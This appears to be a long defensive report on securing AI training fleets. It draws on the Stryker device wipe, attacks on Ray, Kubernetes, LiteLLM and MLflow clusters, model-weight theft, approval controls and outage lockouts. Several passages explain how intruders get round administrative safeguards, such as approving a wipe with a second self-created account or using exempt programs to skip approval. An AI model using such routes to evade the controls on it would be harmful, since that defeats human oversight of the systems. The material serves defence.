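TechRadar's *Stryker hackers allegedly wiped tens of thousands of devices* identifies the stolen account as an Intune administrator's. Researchers at the security company Halcyon, cited in TechTarget's *News brief*, said that either an Intune administrator or a Global Administrator could have sent the wipe commands. The attackers may therefore not have needed the new Global Administrator account for the wipe, although they could have used it if Stryker had disabled the first account. An Intune administrator cannot normally create a Global Administrator, so the stolen account may have held other roles, or the attackers may have found a route that its listed permissions did not show.

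Reports differ on how many devices were wiped. Handala, the group that claimed the attack, said it had wiped more than 200,000 systems, servers and mobile devices in 79 countries. KIRO 7's *Stryker cyberattack* also gives more than 200,000 and quotes a former head of the US cybersecurity agency, who said hundreds of thousands. The lower figure of 80,000 is easier to believe. Stryker has just over 53,000 employees, so 80,000 devices would be about one and a half per employee, and 200,000 would be nearly four. Handala also had a reason to exaggerate. The US Justice Department says Iran's intelligence ministry used the group's website for psychological operations, including claiming credit for this attack.

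Stryker and the US government have confirmed much less than the press reported. Stryker's *Customer Updates* (2026) confirm that an attack disrupted its internal Microsoft systems worldwide and interrupted ordering, manufacturing and shipping. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) confirmed that the attack affected Stryker's Microsoft environment and urged other organisations to guard against similar attacks that misuse legitimate device-management software, partly by requiring a second administrator to approve device wipes. CISA's alert gives no device count and doesn't mention a new Global Administrator.

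The wipe itself apparently needed only Intune, but the attackers also used malware. Stryker first said it had found none, and early headlines called the attack malware-free. On 23 March the company corrected this, saying that the attackers had used a malicious file to run commands that hid their activity, though the file could not spread.

It is also unclear whether the attackers stole anything. Handala claimed to have taken 50 terabytes. TechRadar reports that investigators found no evidence of theft, but The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reports that the group published information taken from the company.

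Recovery from three hours of wipe commands took about three weeks. The trade publication MedTech Dive reports that ordering, shipping and manufacturing did not recover until the first week of April. A limit of 100 wipes an hour would have kept the loss to about 300 devices, if a Global Administrator could not raise it.

Stryker's products that run on Amazon's and Google's clouds kept working, which the company attributes to their separation from its internal systems. One of them, a hospital messaging service called Vocera Ease, was not fully separate because it uses Microsoft's identity service for logins. Stryker says the attack did not involve the login service. If Vocera Ease relied on the same user directory that the new Global Administrator controlled, the attackers could have reached it that way but did not, perhaps for lack of time.

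### How far the case carries over to AI fleets

An AI fleet has several tools with powers like Intune's.

| Tool or role | Ordinary use | Use by an intruder |
|---|---|---|
| Re-imaging tool | Reinstall a faulty node | Erase the disks of every node |
| Cluster administrator | Start, move and stop jobs | Cancel every job, or run a program on every node |
| BMC credentials | Restart a server that has stopped responding | Power off or reinstall whole buildings |
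| Storage administrator | Delete old files to free space | Delete every checkpoint |

A wiped node usually matters less than a wiped laptop. Nodes hold little that exists nowhere else, and operators reinstall them routinely. They are also in a few buildings where technicians can reach them, whereas Stryker's devices were with employees around the world. If an operator can re-image 200 nodes at a time and each batch takes half an hour, a cluster of 10,000 nodes is back in about 25 hours. This estimate assumes that the image store and the re-imaging tool survive. An intruder who can wipe the nodes may be able to delete both, and the operator would then have to rebuild them before restoring any nodes.

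Most AI nodes run Linux, which operators rarely manage through Intune, but office device-management tools can install programs on the laptops of the engineers who run the fleet. An intruder could use such a tool to install software on a scheduler administrator's laptop, wait for the administrator to log in to the cluster, and act through that session. The fleet's reach diagram should therefore include an arrow from the office device manager to every system that engineers administer from a managed laptop. Operators can remove this path by requiring engineers to administer those systems from separate machines that the office tool does not manage.

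Employees already have the access that Handala had to steal. *Messer North America engineer sentenced for New Jersey network sabotage* (Topping, 2026) describes an engineer who locked administrators out of the industrial gas supplier's network in 2023. The company received a demand for $750,000, and records in the case describe plans to target thousands of computers. The engineer was sentenced to 32 months in prison. Locking out the other administrators first is especially dangerous in a fleet with a few central tools, because the people who could stop the damage can no longer use them.

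### Attacks on AI cluster software

Attackers have taken over AI clusters through their management software. The best-documented cases involve Ray, an open-source program that spreads AI work across many machines. Ray's job interface runs any program it receives. Ray's developers did not require a login for it because they expected operators to keep it on a closed network, but many operators left it open to the internet.

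In *ShadowRay 2.0*, Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025), of the security company Oligo, describe a campaign against Ray clusters. The attackers submitted jobs like any other user, then used Ray's scheduler to run their software on every node. They mined cryptocurrency, searched for cloud credentials and kept at least one remote session open for 22 hours. They held their processor use to about 60% to avoid attention. On one cluster, Ray's dashboard showed the GPUs as idle while a hidden program was using them.

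Oligo counted more than 230,000 Ray servers that anyone on the internet could reach, up from a few thousand when it reported an earlier campaign in March 2024. It confirmed only a portion of them as vulnerable or compromised, and some were decoys that researchers had set up to attract attackers. Oligo sells protection against such attacks, though its technical evidence is detailed.

The attackers could have deleted everything on these clusters, but they probably held back because mining makes money only while the machines run. Handala, by contrast, apparently demanded no ransom from Stryker. The Ray campaign is therefore weak evidence of how much damage a more hostile group could do with the same access.

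A second Ray flaw also put clusters on private networks at risk. SC Media's *Critical vulnerability in Ray framework allows remote code execution* reports that if a developer running Ray visited a malicious website, an attacker could run commands through the browser on the developer's machine or on Ray systems near it on the network. Ray's developers fixed the flaw in version 2.52.0, and its details became public in November 2025. Attackers were still using it nine months later. The Next Web's *CISA orders a three-day patch* reports that on 17 August 2026 CISA gave federal agencies until 20 August to install the fix or stop using Ray. An advisory on GitLab also recommends turning on Ray's token authentication.

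A criminal group has tried to destroy Kubernetes clusters. In March 2026 the group, called TeamPCP, put credential-stealing code into official releases of Trivy, a popular security scanner for software. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that the code collected Kubernetes tokens and cloud credentials from the tool's users. Days later the group released a program that checked whether a machine used Iranian time or language settings. If the machine did, and also had access to a Kubernetes cluster, the program wiped every node in the cluster, according to an analysis by the security company Aikido. It did this with a standard Kubernetes feature that operators also use to run telemetry software on every node. On clusters elsewhere, the program installed a backdoor.

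The wiper was active only briefly, and Aikido's researcher told Krebs on Security that there was no reliable way to know whether it had destroyed anything. It is still the closest parallel to Stryker in cluster software, because one credential and one built-in command were enough to reach every node. A closed network gives little protection against this kind of attack, since operators install tools such as Trivy inside it themselves.

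A tool with a modest role can give access to more important systems. LiteLLM is a gateway that lets a company's programs use many AI models through one interface, and it stores the company's passwords for those models. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)* (2026) explains that a feature for testing connections would run a command that the user supplied. The feature checked that the user had a valid key but not what role the key carried. Anyone with the lowest level of access could therefore control the gateway's server and, through it, reach the stored passwords, even though an access list would have shown that person as an ordinary user. Researchers at the security company Horizon3.ai found that a flaw in another component removed the need for a key.

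The other case involves MLflow, which engineers use to record machine-learning experiments. Arghire (2026), in *MLflow Vulnerability Exploited for Cloud Credential Theft*, reports that attackers were using a flaw to make MLflow servers send requests to internal addresses that outsiders cannot reach, and collected credentials and secrets this way. An MLflow server inside the fleet's network is a route to whatever trusts that network, though a team might give it little protection because an experiment log seems harmless.

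### Wiped machines, lost checkpoints and stolen weights

Operators can replace or reinstall wiped machines, so wiping them mainly causes delay. Destroying checkpoints does more damage, because the operator has to repeat all the training since the last surviving copy. Meta's Llama 3 run used 16,384 GPUs for 54 days, or about 21 million GPU-hours. At $3 per GPU-hour, the low end of the cloud price that Lumelsky and Elbaz give for an older Nvidia chip, repeating the run would cost about $64 million and take nearly two months. If a week-old copy survived, the operator would lose seven days and about $8 million.

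Extra copies of data on the main storage system protect against failed disks, but one administrator can delete all of them, and automatic copying may repeat the deletion at a second site. The same administrator account can often reach the backup systems too. Computer Crime Research Center's *CISA Warns Ransomware Gangs Are Now Exploiting Critical VMware vCenter Flaw* describes attacks in 2026 on vCenter, which many companies use to manage their virtual machines. One intrusion there can give access to a company's entire virtual infrastructure, including its backups. An AI operator that runs its scheduler or backup software on virtual machines managed by vCenter is exposed in the same way, even if its GPU nodes do not use vCenter.

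Weight theft is the hardest loss to notice, because the originals stay in place, jobs keep running and no service fails. It is also the only loss that an operator cannot repair. A trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter takes up one terabyte, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in about 13 minutes. The 50 terabytes that Handala claimed to have taken would hold 50 such models.

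An intruder needs only read access to steal a model's weights, but needs permission to delete files to destroy its checkpoints. Every server that answers requests with the model has to read the weights, so the accounts that can read them may far outnumber those that can delete them. Reviewers who look mainly for powerful administrators will miss most of the accounts that could be used for theft.

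Protecting against one of these losses can make another more likely. Backups help an operator recover from deletion, for example, but each one gives a thief another place to copy the weights from. An operator can reduce this conflict by encrypting the backups with a key that the fleet's administrators do not hold. The operator then has to guard the key as carefully as the weights and keep a spare, because losing the key would make the backups unusable.

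## Dividing administrative authority

Operators limit the damage a stolen account can do by dividing authority among several accounts and people. They have four main ways to do this, and each stops some attacks that the others do not.

### Four kinds of limit

Least privilege means giving each account only the permissions its task needs. A program that monitors server temperatures gets permission to read temperatures, so a thief who steals its password gains almost nothing. Least privilege gives little protection when the task itself is dangerous. An engineer whose job is to free disk space across the whole storage system, including the backups, needs permission to delete everything in it.

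Privilege separation means dividing powers among accounts so that no single one holds them all. The operator could split the clean-up job so that one account can delete checkpoints and another can delete backups. Separation alone doesn't limit how many people hold each power. If all 60 engineers in a department can delete checkpoints, a thief who steals any one of their accounts can delete them too.

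Per-component administration means separate administrators and credentials for each component, such as storage, network, scheduler and hardware. An intruder who takes over the scheduler may be able to record the passwords of everyone who logs in to manage it, but with separate credentials those passwords don't work on other components. Separate administration doesn't help if checkpoints and backups are on the same storage system, because one team then controls both.

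Two-person approval requires a second authorised person to agree before a sensitive action runs. It is the only one of the four that can stop engineers from misusing permissions they need for their work. It has no effect on actions that operators have not classed as sensitive, which often include read operations.

| Event | What stops it | Why the other three may not |
|---|---|---|
| A thief steals the password of a disk-monitoring program that has no need to read model weights but can | Least privilege | Reading needs no approval, and the program belongs to one component |
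| A faulty clean-up script deletes checkpoints and their backups | Privilege separation | The script's task covers both, they share a storage system, and routine deletions need no approval |
| A compromised scheduler records the passwords of administrators who also run the network | Per-component administration | The administrators need both sets of powers, and logging in needs no approval |
| A storage engineer with a grudge deletes a run's checkpoints | Two-person approval | Deleting checkpoints is part of the job |

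These limits take work to maintain, so few operators can apply all of them everywhere. *Design for Least Privilege*, a chapter by Barrett, Joyner and colleagues in the Google book *Building Secure and Reliable Systems*, advises classifying access by how much harm it could do. In its example, everyone in the company can read public data, but nobody has permanent permission to read the most sensitive data. The chapter also recommends testing each role by attempting actions it should and should not allow.

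### Components and actions

An operator can plan how to divide administrative authority by making a table of the fleet's components and the actions an account can take on each. In this example, seven teams share the work, and "with approval" means that someone from another team must agree. The aim is to prevent any single account from both destroying a training run and deleting its backups.

| Component | Read | Change | Delete | Grant access |
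|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduler | All engineers | Scheduler team | Researchers for their own jobs; scheduler team, with approval above 20 jobs | Identity team, with approval |
| Storage and checkpoints | Each job, its own data | Each job can add checkpoints but not alter old ones | Storage team, with approval | Identity team, with approval |
| Network fabric | Network team, monitoring | Network team, in stages | Network team, with approval | Identity team, with approval |
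| Identity | Identity team, auditors | Identity team, with approval | Identity team, with approval | Identity team, with approval |
| Node images | Every node | Image team, after review | Image team, except the last ten versions | Identity team, with approval |
| Hardware controllers | Hardware team | Hardware team | Hardware team, with approval to wipe more than 20 servers | Identity team, with approval |
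| Backups | Backup team | Nobody | Backup team, with approval, after 30 days | Backup team, with approval, in its own login system |

The storage team can delete checkpoints but cannot log in to the backups, and the backup team cannot delete checkpoints. If the backups accepted logins from the fleet's identity service, one corrupt or compromised identity administrator would need only a careless approver to gain access to both copies. The backup team therefore needs its own login system.

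The scheduler and image teams have indirect access to storage because they can run programs on nodes that hold storage credentials. For this reason, jobs in the table can add checkpoints but not alter or delete old ones, and the storage system has to enforce that rule. An intruder could still make a job write damaged checkpoints, which the backup system would then copy. Older copies are kept for at least 30 days, so staff need to test a restore more often than every 30 days.

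Backups are safer if the backup system fetches data from the storage system with a read-only account. If the storage system sends the data instead, it holds a credential for writing to the backups. The backup servers should not boot from the fleet's node image or share its BMC passwords, because the image and hardware teams could then reach those servers.

Dividing administrative authority among the scheduler, image and backup teams protects a run from destruction much better than it protects the weights from theft, because each team can still read checkpoints, either directly or through the nodes it controls.

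### Roles in Kubernetes

Kubernetes can enforce part of such a table through role-based access control. An administrator writes a role, which lists permitted actions (such as read, create or delete) on types of object (such as programs or stored passwords). The role covers either one namespace or the whole cluster. A second record, called a binding, assigns the role to a person, a group or a program. The API server identifies the sender of each request and refuses it unless one of the sender's roles permits the action. Roles can only add permissions, so to stop someone from deleting objects, the administrator has to leave deletion out of every role that person holds.

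Kubernetes normally stops people from creating a role with more permissions than they have, but they can get around this indirectly. Anyone who can start a program in a namespace can usually run it under any service account in that namespace and give it any secret stored there. A role that permits only starting programs may therefore give its holder the permissions of the most powerful service account in the namespace.

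Roles apply only to requests that reach the API server, so they cannot stop one program from attacking another on the same node. Containers on a node share one operating-system kernel. A program that exploits a flaw in the kernel, or that an administrator has allowed to run with full rights over the host, can take over the node and use the credentials of every other program on it. If eight teams each use one GPU in an eight-GPU server, a breakout by one team's program exposes the other seven teams.

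Google sorts work into four classes by security needs and runs different classes on different machines (Google, 2024). Critical services, such as identity management, run on dedicated machines, while untrusted code and experiments run on development machines. Sandboxing each untrusted program also helps, but it can reduce efficiency by a double-digit percentage. Each pool of machines has idle capacity that the others cannot easily use. To move a machine between pools, Google has to clear its work, reboot it and check its firmware.

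Large training jobs usually take whole nodes, so different teams' work rarely shares one. But monitoring and storage agents run on every node, and if one of them holds a cluster-wide credential, an intruder on any node can use it to reach the whole cluster.

### Limits above the administrator

An administrator who can edit the rules of a cloud account can usually remove any restriction in it. Cloud companies therefore let customers set limits from outside the account. On Amazon's cloud, a customer can group its accounts into an organisation and attach a policy that caps what anyone in an account can do, including the root user, who otherwise has full control. The policy grants no permissions, so a request succeeds only if the account's own rules allow it and the policy does not block it.

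An operator can keep its training systems in one account and its backups in another, with a policy that blocks deletion of backups. An intruder with full control of the training account then can't reach the backups, and the policy stops an intruder who controls the backup account from deleting them. The remaining risk is the organisation's management account, which sets the policies and is not subject to them, so the operator should run no other work in it and give very few people access.

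An operator that owns its data centres has no cloud company to enforce such limits. It can get a similar effect from storage that prevents anyone from deleting a copy before a set date, as long as the fleet's administrators cannot reinstall the storage system.

### Time limits and tiers

Many administrators hold powerful roles permanently, although they need them only for a few hours a month. At Google, most people who maintain a service are eligible for its role but do not hold it by default. They request membership when they need it, give a reason and wait for a colleague to approve. The membership typically expires in less than a day. *Hardening Intune* (Perez, 2026), a configuration guide from the security company TrustedSec, suggests limiting access to four hours for Intune administrators and one hour for Global Administrators.

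An administrator who activates a role for four hours, ten times a month, holds it for 40 of about 720 hours, or less than 6% of the time. Limiting that time matters because attackers often steal a session token, the record that keeps a user logged in, instead of a password. TrustedSec's *The Privileged Roles Nobody Talks About* points out that if the role is permanent, a stolen token gives the attacker its powers at any hour.

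An intruder with a stolen token could activate the role. Operators can prevent this by requiring a new hardware key check for each activation, since the key's secret never leaves the device. Time limits do little once the intruder has an active role. The Stryker attackers reportedly wiped about 440 devices a minute. At that rate, they could have wiped more than 26,000 within a one-hour limit.

Tiered administration protects against an intruder who acts through an administrator's laptop while the administrator's privileges are legitimately activated. The operator puts the systems that control everything else, such as the identity service, in a top tier, with ordinary servers and office computers below. Administrators manage the top tier only from dedicated, locked-down computers. Petri's *Why Microsoft Intune Belongs in the Tier 0 Identity Control Plane* argues that device-management tools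 belong in the top tier too. In an AI fleet, that tier would also include the image build system, the scheduler's administrator accounts and the store of BMC passwords, because each can be used to reach every node.

Experts disagree about the dedicated computers. Perez recommends at least two for each critical function. Barrett and colleagues consider a second set of workstations expensive and hard to sustain, because users want the same features on both and managers lose interest. They prefer that administrators make requests from ordinary managed computers and confirm the riskiest ones on a locked-down phone. An AI developer with a few dozen fleet administrators could probably maintain separate computers, but Google's experience suggests that the arrangement deteriorates without continued attention.

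### Reviewed requests instead of logins

Administrators traditionally repair servers by logging in through SSH, a program that opens a remote command line. An account with full SSH access can run any command, and the log may record little more than the connection. Google has replaced most of these logins with tools that accept only specific requests.

*Building Secure and Reliable Systems* describes Google's Tool Proxy. An engineer who wants to stop a production job sends the command to the proxy, which records it and checks whether the engineer's group may use the requested tool. If the command is sensitive, the proxy waits for someone in a second group to approve it. It then runs the command and returns the result. Outside emergencies, the servers refuse administrative commands from any other source.

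The proxy can also limit how quickly machines restart, which contains honest mistakes as well as attacks. In their talk *Zero Touch Prod*, Google engineers Czapiński and Wolafka (2019) give the example of someone who means to shut down a service in an empty cluster but mistypes the name and targets a busy one instead. Google estimates that about 13% of the outages it evaluated could have been prevented or made less severe if people had changed production only through automation, pre-checked requests or a logged emergency procedure. This is the company's own estimate of what might have happened, but it is one of the few published figures on how much such controls help.

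If a proxy fails, engineers may lose their normal way to make repairs, so Google runs several copies. A mistake in the proxy's policy can allow too much or too little. The proxy is also an attractive target for attackers, although Google limits the danger by running each command with the requester's permissions instead of giving the proxy its own.

Barrett and colleagues use a program that sends configuration files to web servers to show how a narrower tool reduces what a thief can do. If the program logs in through SSH, anyone who steals its credential controls every server. The operator can instead allow it only to deliver a file, which the server checks before restarting. The server can also require a signature from a separate system, so that a thief cannot deliver a false file, and a token from an independent rate limiter, so that a fault cannot cause every server to update at once.

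The same design would suit an AI cluster's node images, provided the signing system accepts only reviewed changes. Google has a similar rule for most of its production programs, which it builds from code that a colleague has reviewed. A few low-level infrastructure teams keep SSH access but need a second person's authorisation to use it.

### What Anthropic reports

Google's account covers its production systems in general, while Anthropic has published more about access to AI models. In May 2025, Anthropic reported that any employee who needs access to model weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's authorisation, and that the permission expires automatically. The company also requires extra reviews for some code changes, and 5.2% of its staff worked in security or related roles.

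Anthropic also began to limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Because the weights are large, a slower connection gives security staff more time to notice a theft. Copying out a one-terabyte model would take about 13 minutes at 10 gigabits per second, but about 22 hours at 100 megabits per second. In 2025 Anthropic called the controls preliminary, and expected them to make undetected theft very difficult only once the limits were low enough.

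Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard covers most criminal groups and "basic" insiders, whom it defines as people without access to the systems that process weights. It excludes insiders who have that access or can request it, the same people the two-person rule governs. The rule probably makes theft harder for them, but Anthropic did not claim to be protected against them.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that by August 2026 the company had reduced the number of people and programs with standing access to weights or customer data, and had set its clusters to block all outbound traffic by default. Reducing the number of programs matters because a person can't approve every read a model server makes of the weights, so the server needs standing access. For this work, Anthropic temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and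 privacy, and its product teams paused most new features.

Controls on weights do not cover use of the model. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few contractors exploited a flaw to get an API key, which let them use models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, these included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models. Nobody took any weights, and Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, but the access had already been open for several weeks.

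### RAND's recommendations

A 2024 report by the research organisation RAND on securing model weights defines five levels of security. The lowest should stop amateurs, and the highest should withstand priority operations by the most capable states. The report recommends that developers keep all copies of the weights on a small number of monitored systems, reduce the number of people with access, and set up programmes against insider threats. It also recommends confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted in memory while a processor works on it.

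These recommendations mostly apply least privilege to read access, which approval rules limited to deletions and changes do not cover. They do much less to protect checkpoints from destruction.

RAND's assessment of the highest security level has influenced company policy since 2024. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's revised safety policy, reports that RAND considered robust protection against state-level attackers "currently not possible" without help from national security agencies. The revised policy separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

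In May 2026, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks, which have no connection to ordinary ones, would be feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototypes and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. It aims to complete most of a wider list of security improvements by July 2027. By January 2027, it also aims to keep central records of all its critical AI development work and use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by insiders.

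### CISA's advice after the Stryker attack

A week after the attack on Stryker, CISA recommended that organisations using Intune and similar tools limit the actions each administrator can take and the devices those actions apply to. It also recommended using login methods that resist phishing, such as hardware keys, and requiring a second administrator to approve device wipes and sensitive changes to applications, scripts, roles and settings. CISA's *Enable Multiple Administrative Approval (MAA) for Access Policies* (2025) had already listed this approval requirement as a countermeasure almost exactly a year before the attack.

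Microsoft (2026), in guidance that CISA endorsed, recommends keeping the most powerful roles out of daily work, making access to powerful roles expire, and deciding in advance who can approve requests and how quickly. Perez suggests separating routine roles from destructive ones, so that help-desk staff can lock or restart a device but not wipe it. An AI cluster operator could likewise let most engineers restart a node but only a few reinstall one.

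Microsoft's *Use access policies to require multi admin approval* explains that administrators cannot approve their own requests, and that even a Global Administrator needs a different person's approval. Changes to the approval rules also need approval.

### One account that can act as two people

McMurry (2026), who writes for a security vendor, argues in *CISA Got It Partially Right. Here's What They Missed* that the approval rule would only delay an intruder with Global Administrator rights, who could create a second account, make it an approver and approve the wipe within minutes. *Lessons from the Stryker Incident and Microsoft 365 Recommendations*, by the incident response company NSB Cyber, agrees that this works under default settings.

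Perez, by contrast, believes the approval rule would have prevented most attacks of this kind. The answer depends on who controls the list of approvers. Intune enforces the rule, but the approvers are a group in Microsoft's identity service, where a Global Administrator can normally add members to groups. If the intruder has only an Intune administrator's account and can't reach the identity service, the rule should hold. Perez tells companies to remove permanent Global Administrators before turning on approval, and to require a second person to approve each activation of that role.

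An operator should protect the list of approvers at least as well as the action they approve. Companies can make even top administrators follow approval requirements. According to Microsoft's *Enforce policy approval settings for admins*, since August 2024 Global Administrators can no longer bypass the approval settings on access packages, which are bundles of permissions that users can request.

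McMurry also proposes automatically cancelling an administrator's sessions after five wipes in 15 minutes. At the rate reported for the Stryker attack, an intruder would reach the fifth wipe in less than a second. If cancelling the sessions took a minute, the intruder would wipe about 440 devices instead of nearly 80,000.

Programs can also provide a way around approval. *Intune Multi Admin Approval Now Enforced on Graph API Calls* (Reinhard, 2026) reports that until June the approval rule covered only actions by signed-in people, so a program with its own credentials could change protected settings without approval. Microsoft's guidance from March 2026, however, indicates that the rule covered actions through Intune's programming interface. Companies can still exempt particular programs if a second administrator approves each exemption, and an intruder who steals an exempt program's credentials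 can skip the approval.

Settings in other products can also defeat the rule. In *Access requests block approving your own access*, a question on the support forum of the identity company Okta, a customer reports that group owners who act as approvers can approve their own requests. Operators should test for this by having someone request a harmless action and then try every way to approve it alone.

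### Approval by habit

An approver who sees 40 requests a day handles about 10,000 a year, and perhaps none of them is malicious. People in that position tend to approve requests without checking them carefully. Anthropic had a similar problem when it checked its training environments for faults. In some cases, human reviewers dismissed warnings from automated monitors as false alarms, and flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

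Social pressure adds to the problem, because an engineer may not want to refuse a manager standing at the desk. Barrett and colleagues suggest letting approvers refer a doubtful request to a security team afterwards, and having someone independent audit a share of approvals. They think an approval system has little value if people do not feel able to refuse.

Operators can also send approvers fewer requests. Google's proxies run safe commands, such as listing how much capacity a service uses, without approval. Each request should be specific enough to judge. An approver can check the list in a request to "wipe these 12 nodes" but can't know what someone will do with an hour of administrator access. If the tool shows the number of affected machines, a request to wipe 12,000 will look odd even to a tired approver.

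### One identity system behind every account

Suppose five engineers can request a wipe, three others can approve it, and an intruder has a 2% chance each year of taking over any given account. If wipes don't need approval, the intruder needs only one of the five accounts, and the chance of getting at least one is 9.6% a year. If they do, the intruder needs an account from each group, and the chance falls to about 0.6%. Both figures assume the takeovers are independent.

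If all eight people log in through one identity system, and an intruder has a 0.5% chance each year of taking it over, the total risk rises to about 1.1%. Adding approvers cannot bring it below 0.5%. Dividing administration by component has the same weakness, because separate storage and network accounts provide little protection if one identity administrator can reset both passwords.

The approvers' computers can also share a weakness. In many companies, one central tool manages all of them, so an intruder who can take over one may be able to take over several. Barrett and colleagues recommend requiring both a colleague's approval, which guards against a dishonest employee, and the requester's confirmation on a phone, which guards against compromised computers.

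A phone doesn't help if the intruder controls the identity system and can register a new phone. Approvers could instead sign requests with hardware keys, and the storage system could check the signatures against its own list of keys. Somebody would have to update the list whenever an approver joins, leaves or loses a key. The work is probably worthwhile for backups and model weights, but for few other things.

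### Staff and delay

An on-call rota in which each person covers one week in six needs six people. If each of the seven teams in the table had its own rota, the operator would need 42 people. A smaller company could manage with 12 people in two groups, one running the fleet and its identity service and the other running the backups. This keeps the most important division but gives up the protection between components.

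Approval also takes time. Intune does not notify approvers of new requests, so requesters have to contact them, and requests expire if they are not completed within three days. In *Multi admin approval request for delete a device*, a question on Microsoft's support forum, a user describes deletion requests that were stuck for three days because the approvers could not see them. A company that requires approval for all role changes before setting up its approvers properly may be unable to give them the role they need. Microsoft's remedy is to delete that rule, fix the roles and create the rule again.

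Such delays would be far more disruptive in a large training run. At the failure rate Meta measured, a job on 100,000 GPUs loses a machine about every 18 minutes. If each replacement had to wait 10 minutes for approval, the job could spend more than half its time waiting. Routine repairs therefore have to go ahead without approval, which should be required only for large or irreversible actions, such as wiping more than 20 servers or deleting any checkpoint. The limit has to count all the servers wiped in a given period. If it applied to each request separately, an intruder could wipe 10,000 servers without approval by sending 500 requests for 20 each.

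## Out-of-band control and emergency access

Logins, approvals and proxies have to work before an engineer can repair anything. If one of them depends on the system that has failed, the engineer may know what to fix but be unable to reach it. OpenAI's engineers faced this lockout problem in December 2024, when the command to remove a faulty service had to go through the API servers that the service had overloaded.

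GitHub, which stores source code for other companies, also keeps its own code on github.com. If the site went down, its engineers would lose access to the code they needed to repair it, so GitHub maintains a mirror elsewhere.

### Looking for loops

An operator can find many lockouts in advance by drawing a diagram. The operator assumes that one system has failed, lists the tools engineers would use to repair it, and draws an arrow from each tool to everything it needs to work, then from each of those things to whatever they need, and so on. If any chain of arrows leads from a tool back to the failed system, that tool won't work for the repair.

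The table applies this test to an imaginary cluster whose Kubernetes control plane has stopped.

| Recovery tool | What it needs | Loop? |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment pipeline, to undo the last change | API servers | Yes, immediately |
| Remote login to a node through a gateway | The gateway, which runs as a program on the same cluster | Yes, if the gateway's node restarts |
| BMC console | Management network and a password store on a separate server | No |
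| Phone call to a technician on site | A staff directory that requires the company login, which runs on the cluster | Yes, unless someone has printed the numbers |

People who draw such dependency diagrams from memory miss things. Meta (2022) describes a system called BellJar that tests dependencies by experiment. BellJar gives a team a set of empty machines and blocks all their network connections except those to services the team has listed as necessary. The team then runs its recovery procedure to see whether it brings the system up. Most teams start with everything available and shorten the list until the recovery fails.

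Meta uses BellJar to identify only what a system needs to start, because the usual method, removing a dependency to see what happens, requires too many tests. With 1,000 possible dependencies, removing them one at a time takes 1,000 tests, and removing every pair takes 499,500. Meta combines the BellJar results from many teams into one recovery diagram, and has found that it differs from the connections visible in normal traffic. An operator therefore can't get a reliable recovery diagram just by watching which systems communicate on an ordinary day.

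Many of the dependencies Meta found were accidental. An authorisation check made some emergency tools depend on the company's web front end. Routine upgrades from Python 2 to Python 3 made recovery tools depend on obscure services, and logging libraries could crash the tools that start containers. DNS dependencies were widespread, partly because engineers forget that DNS is a remote service. Since any software release can add such a dependency, teams can run their BellJar tests on every new version before it goes live.

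Even so, Meta missed a circular dependency in its own scheduler. *(Almost) Fail & Tell* (Lopreiato, Iyengar and colleagues, 2026) describes a faulty release that made a cluster's scheduler stop jobs that should have kept running. One was the database the scheduler depended on, which someone had placed under that scheduler when it should have been under a separate one. When the database stopped, so did the scheduler, and engineers could not undo the release because that also required the scheduler.

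Meta's engineers recovered with a tool that starts a container directly on a machine, without any scheduler. They used it to run a temporary copy of the scheduler with the faulty code switched off, which restarted the stopped jobs, and then rolled back the release in the normal way. Because Meta had released the change in stages, the fault affected only one data centre, and engineers sent users to others while they worked. The incident is good evidence for having a tool that can break a circular dependency, as well as tests that look for such dependencies.

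### AWS, 7 December 2021

AWS runs a main network and an internal network in its Northern Virginia region. Customers' programs and most AWS services use the main network. The internal network hosts services that other AWS services rely on, including monitoring, internal DNS, authorisation and parts of the EC2 control plane. Network devices connect the two.

At 7:30 am Pacific time on 7 December 2021, an automated job added capacity to a service on the main network. According to AWS (2021), this caused many programs on the internal network to behave unexpectedly and open so many connections that they overwhelmed the devices linking the two networks. The delays caused errors, and the programs' retries kept the devices congested. The programs should have waited longer between attempts, but a hidden fault in code that had run for years prevented this.

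The congestion immediately cut off live monitoring data. Engineers worked from logs instead and first found DNS errors, so they focused on moving internal DNS traffic away from the congested devices. By 9:28 am DNS was working again, but the congestion remained and engineers still had no monitoring data. They then looked for the largest sources of traffic, switched off some heavy services and added network capacity.

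Their progress was slow, partly because they could not see what was happening and partly because AWS's deployment systems also ran on the internal network. They also had to avoid hasty changes that could have broken customers' programs, most of which were still working. The congestion eased considerably by 1:34 pm, and the devices had fully recovered by 2:22 pm, nearly seven hours after the fault began.

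AWS also had trouble telling customers about the outage. The tool behind its public status page failed to switch to a standby region, so the first updates did not appear until 8:22 am. Customers had difficulty opening support requests until 2:25 pm because the support centre also used the internal network.

Running virtual servers were unaffected, but if a customer's container failed, AWS could not restart it. API Gateway, a service that passes requests to customers' programs, also had a circular dependency. Many of its servers had to be replaced, and the automated replacement process needed the EC2 control plane. API Gateway had largely recovered by 4:37 pm, more than two hours after the network did.

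The internal network was separate from the one customers used, but this did not help the engineers, because both the fault and their repair tools were on the internal network. Whether a path is out of band depends on what has failed. The engineers could still make changes, but a simple tool that read traffic counts from the connecting devices by another route might have spared them from working on DNS first. AWS does not estimate how much sooner it would have recovered with working monitoring.

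### Facebook, 4 October 2021

Two months earlier, Facebook (now Meta) had suffered a more complete lockout. Its platforms were offline for about six hours, according to the Pixel Envy blog post *Facebook Releases More Details About the Cause of Yesterday's Six-Hour Outage*.

The failure began in the backbone, the private network that connects all of Facebook's data centres. During routine maintenance, a command meant to assess the backbone's spare capacity disconnected every link (Facebook, 2021). An audit program should have blocked the command, but it had a bug.

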